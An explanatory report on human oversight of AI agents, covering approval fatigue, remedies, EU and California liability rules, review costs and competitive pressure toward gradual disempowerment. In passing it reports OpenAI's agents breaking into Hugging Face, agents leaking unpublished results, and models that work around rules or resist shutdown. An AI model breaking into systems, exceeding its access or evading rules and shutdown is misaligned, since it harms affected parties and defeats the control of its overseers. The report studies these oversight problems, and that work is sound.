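The evidence for fatigue is fairly direct because it includes the test with planted commands. It is plausible that people who supervise agents lose skills, but the evidence is weaker because much of it comes from older forms of automation, chatbot use and developers' own accounts. The training loop is possible, but Mitchell and colleagues have not shown that it is happening. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine judge the results it returns, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions while a long plan is already under way.

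If overseers lose skill when they stop doing the work themselves, appointing a competent one once would not be enough. A bank might assign an experienced loan officer to supervise its agent, as the AI Act's rules for deployers require, but three years later the officer may have barely assessed a loan unaided.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues propose many supports for overseers, some built into the agent and others into the way an organisation works. They did not test these supports, though other researchers have tested a few. The table lists some of them, and the measure that Wilson and colleagues tried, with the problems they are meant to solve.

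| Problem | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers start from the machine's answer | Reviewers record their own view before seeing it | Green cites experiments in which this improved results |
| Reviewers adopt the machine's bias | Reviewers take an implicit association test first | Wilson and colleagues found a 13% improvement on one measure |
| Approval fatigue | Agents ask less often and group related actions; reviewers take breaks and rotate | Mitchell and colleagues propose this but report no trial with agents |
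| Loss of skill | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI | Mitchell and colleagues propose this but report no trial with agents |
| Nobody notices that review has become careless | Managers plant known errors | Anthropic used this to measure review, not to improve it |

Several of these remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Tracking how long reviewers spend on each case is a form of workplace surveillance, and staff could get around it by leaving a file open while they do something else. A test with planted errors is harder to cheat, and it would give a company the sort of evidence that Uber lacked in Amsterdam.

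Green would put the burden on the institution instead of the reviewer. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. This answers the charge that oversight legitimises bad systems, because an agency could no longer use the presence of a human reviewer to avoid asking whether it should use the system at all. Nobody appears to have tested the whole scheme, but parts of it have precedents. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

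The experiments would transfer easily to a bank or an employer, but the public vote would not, since a private company has no electorate. Keeping the experiments current would be harder for agents, because each major update to an agent could change the errors that reviewers need to catch.

Neither approach does much about the speed of agents. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she approves each reply, she saves little time. If she checks only the overall pattern, she may find out too late that the agent has been giving away unpublished results. They propose that she set rules, priorities and limits before the agent starts, including when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules. They call this anticipatory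 oversight and intend it to supplement intervention during the work.

This proposal fits how the developers in the interviews already work, and it uses people's attention where they seem most willing to give it. But it is philosophical and untested, and it relies on people to set sensible limits, which they often fail to do. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules approving certain commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

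Baum and colleagues consider anticipatory oversight arguably compatible with Article 14. It would not by itself satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, because a loan agent could follow excellent rules and still refuse an applicant whose case no human had reviewed.

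## Whether liability and competition keep humans in control

Setting limits for an agent and checking its work both take staff time. A company will pay for that time if the law effectively compels it to, or if the agent's mistakes would cost more than the staff time. Liability rules determine how much of a mistake's cost the company bears, and competition affects how much it can afford to spend on preventing mistakes.

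### The case that law will keep AI deferential

A hospital or a bank needs permission to operate, insurance against mistakes and someone who can answer to a regulator or a court. An AI agent cannot hold a medical licence or pay damages. Organisations in regulated industries therefore have a reason to keep people in charge who can explain what an agent did and stop it, however capable agents become.

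The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating insurance risk. Most still ran on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

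They also predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Regulation would cover the cases where market forces are not enough.

The list of 50 uses is better evidence of slow adoption than of human control, because a decades-old formula can make decisions alone, as a modern agent can. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025, when unreliability was a major barrier to using agents. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the prediction now depends more on the law.

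Narayanan and Kapoor also expect human approval of every action to become a rubber stamp in most settings, or to lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, narrow access permissions and actions that people can reverse. Even on this optimistic view of the law, people would usually be able to step in but would rarely review each decision.

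Insurance is currently the weakest part of the case. Insurers could in principle inspect a company's oversight and charge more if it is poor. But *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) points to exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A company without cover has more to lose from a mistake, which should make it more careful, but an insurer that refuses the risk has no reason to inspect the company's oversight.

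### Product liability in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It treats software as a product, even if customers only use it through the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand.

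Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after 8 December. Many states will probably be late. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that Germany's new rules start on 9 December.

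Injured people normally have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This is difficult when the product is an AI system, so the directive helps them in several ways. A court must presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to hand over;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
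- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. In cases that are too technically complex to prove even after evidence is disclosed, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

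The presumption about safety rules could add a financial reason to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, someone injured by a high-risk system that nobody could effectively stop could argue that the breach makes the system defective. The directive's preamble gives the similar example of a product that lacks legally required logging.

Human review does little to reduce what the manufacturer owes. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage. If a hospital's defective AI system harms a patient, its maker owes the patient the same amount even if a nurse should have noticed the mistake.

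The manufacturer may pay less if the victim was at fault, which matters for people who supervise their own agents. If a customer approves a command that deletes their family photos, the manufacturer could blame the customer. The customer could reply that careless approval is foreseeable, since the preamble counts machine users' lapses of concentration as foreseeable behaviour that manufacturers have to consider. No court has had to decide this yet.

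The directive's biggest limit is the type of harm it covers. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data they don't use for work, but not for purely financial loss, privacy breaches or discrimination. Someone wrongly refused a loan or a job by an agent would usually get nothing under it, although the AI Act treats lending and hiring decisions as high-risk uses that need human oversight. The directive forbids contract terms that limit the manufacturer's liability, but only for the harms it covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the client. The directive does not change that, because those losses are purely financial.

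The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of this gap by helping people sue under national laws that require proof of fault. Courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*. Article 4 of the proposal would have tied compensation to human oversight, because designing a high-risk system that people could not effectively oversee was one of the breaches that could support this presumption.

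The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal became official that October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

A year later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has also said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). But the Act works mainly through duties and fines, and fines don't compensate people harmed by an agent.

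### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

No defendant had won with that argument when legislators considered the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline made a similar argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

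The law does not make anyone automatically liable, because the claimant must still prove the rest of the case. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. So although a developer cannot blame its agent, it can still blame the customer's employee who approved the agent's action. The customer can cite careful review as evidence that it took reasonable care. Human review can therefore affect who pays, and how much, more in California than under the EU directive.

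### Doctors and driverless cars

The law can treat people who use AI systems differently in medicine than in automated driving. If a doctor follows an AI system's wrong diagnosis, courts generally ask whether a competent doctor would have done the same. If not, the doctor is liable, and usually the hospital or an insurer pays. Reviewing the system's output does not remove the doctor's liability, because using professional judgement is the doctor's job. Without the doctor, a hospital would have no licensed person to make the diagnosis.

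The magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models but has hired 55% more radiologists. Growing demand for scans may explain the hiring as well as the law does. Keeping doctors also doesn't guarantee that they will correct the AI's mistakes. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing torn knee ligaments, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

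In automated driving, the law increasingly lets the human stop supervising if a company takes responsibility. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, a person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving system is in control. The company behind the system answers to the regulator for how the car drives. An insurer pays crash victims and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

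Liability requires someone to be answerable, but a company with enough money and a good enough safety record can fill that role without a human watching each decision. Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to show that safer companies do better in the market. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think the threat of losing a licence helped produce this result. This is good evidence that regulation can reward safe companies, but Waymo's taxis have no driver, so rewarding safety doesn't necessarily keep humans in control.

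### Who takes the blame

In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver was supposed to be watching the road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, despite having had little control over it. The Arizona driver bore some blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture, and a person watching a car that nearly always drives itself will struggle to stay alert.

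Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, similarly argues that companies give the people who review automated decisions responsibility but little power, and that the executives and engineers who design the process should answer for it.

The law already goes some way towards making companies, rather than individual employees, pay compensation. Employers generally pay for their staff's mistakes, Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, and the EU directive stops manufacturers from reducing a victim's compensation for a defective product because a reviewer was also careless. The moral crumple zone is a bigger problem for criminal charges, professional discipline and dismissal, because a company can't bear those for an employee.

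### What careful review costs

A company that has to pay for mistakes still chooses how much review to buy. In an invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 100 of which are errors, and reviewers cost €40 an hour. Reviewers who spend 30 seconds on each action need 83 hours a day and catch 20 errors, while those who spend three minutes need 500 hours and catch 80.

Each day, careful review costs €16,667 more than quick review and catches 60 more errors, or about €278 per extra error caught. It saves the company money only if a missed error costs the company more than that. The table shows the company's total daily cost for reviewers and missed errors.

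| Review | Cost of reviewers | Errors missed | Total if a missed error costs €200 | Total if a missed error costs €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 100 | €20,000 | €100,000 |
| 30 seconds | €3,333 | 80 | €19,333 | €83,333 |
| 3 minutes | €20,000 | 20 | €24,000 | €40,000 |

At €200 per missed error, the company does best with a quick review that misses four errors out of five. At €1,000, careful review is much cheaper overall. Suppose that each missed error does €1,000 of harm, but only one victim in five gets compensation. The company's expected cost per missed error is then €200 again, so it has reason to choose the quick review. Rules that make it easier for victims to prove a case, like the presumptions in the EU directive, can therefore improve oversight even though they don't mention it.

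A rule that requires only a reviewer's presence does not help much here. It stops the company from skipping review, but the company can still comply with a quick review, which costs a sixth as much as a careful one.

The financial case for careful review weakens further as agents improve. If the agent made 10 errors a day instead of 100, and reviewers caught the same proportions, each extra error caught would cost about €2,778. Careful review would then make financial sense only for serious errors.

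Clyde argues that a company with enough reviewers to check decisions properly would not need automation, since the reviewers could make the decisions themselves. This goes too far, because checking a piece of work for three minutes may be much cheaper than spending an hour producing it. Companies can also review selectively. If the riskiest 1,000 actions contained 60 of the errors, carefully reviewing only those actions would take 50 hours and catch 48 errors, at a cost of about €42 per error. But a lender that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR cannot review selectively, because a person has to consider each refusal.

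Customers could pay extra for careful review, but they can't easily tell whether they are getting it. Bauer argues that regulators have the same problem. They can check that a company appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person could catch and reverse a mistake.

Bauer proposes that the provider promise the customer a payment if its oversight fails. Suppose a failure costs the customer €1,000, and the customer can prove it half the time. To break even on average, the customer needs a promised payment of at least €2,000, which is the loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. Courts may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the actual loss. English courts are more flexible if the clause protects a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted keeping human expertise available as such an interest. Bauer runs a compliance firm and chose the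 model's main values rather than estimating them from data, but the calculation above doesn't depend on them.

### Competition between companies and between states

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control to AI without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, that need weakens. A company that removes people from its decisions works faster and at lower cost, so its rivals have to follow or lose customers. States face similar pressure from other states, and companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit lobbying for looser rules.

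Recent events in the EU fit this account fairly well. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to Stanciuc. Legislators have since postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. But competition was not the only cause of the withdrawal. American opposition may have influenced it, though the proposal was already in trouble, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out. The EU has not repealed the stricter product liability rules it adopted in 2024.

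Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut safety are an old problem with known solutions. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all cut corners while other people bore the cost. They argue that the race stopped once regulation made companies bear that cost themselves. A common rule also protects careful companies from careless rivals. If every bank that lends to Europeans must review its loan refusals, a bank that reviews them is at no disadvantage to an American competitor in the same market.

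This works only if authorities enforce the substance of the rule. If they check only that a reviewer exists, a bank that spends 30 seconds on each case can undercut one that spends three minutes while still complying. Common rules also don't protect a European company that competes abroad. Nor do they protect one whose agents write software, since neither Article 14 nor Article 22 ordinarily covers that work.

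The argument about states is harder to answer because the rules meant to stop the race are themselves under pressure. Governments regulated past industries despite their lobbying, but a government that came to depend on AI for its revenue or defence would have more to lose by slowing it down. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, though the pressure may be greatest there.

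Some buyers may want control even where no law requires it. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft requires the models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft wrote it without a legal mandate and can change it at any time. The company had not yet used the draft in training, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

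Competition probably threatens some parts of the code more than others. A model that accepts shutdown costs its users almost nothing until they need to stop it, whereas careful review in the invented example costs €20,000 a day. Companies therefore have much less reason to give up the off switch than to cut back on reviewers. A company risks more by promising that its model will fail a task rather than work around a rule, since a customer may switch to a rival whose model gets the job done.
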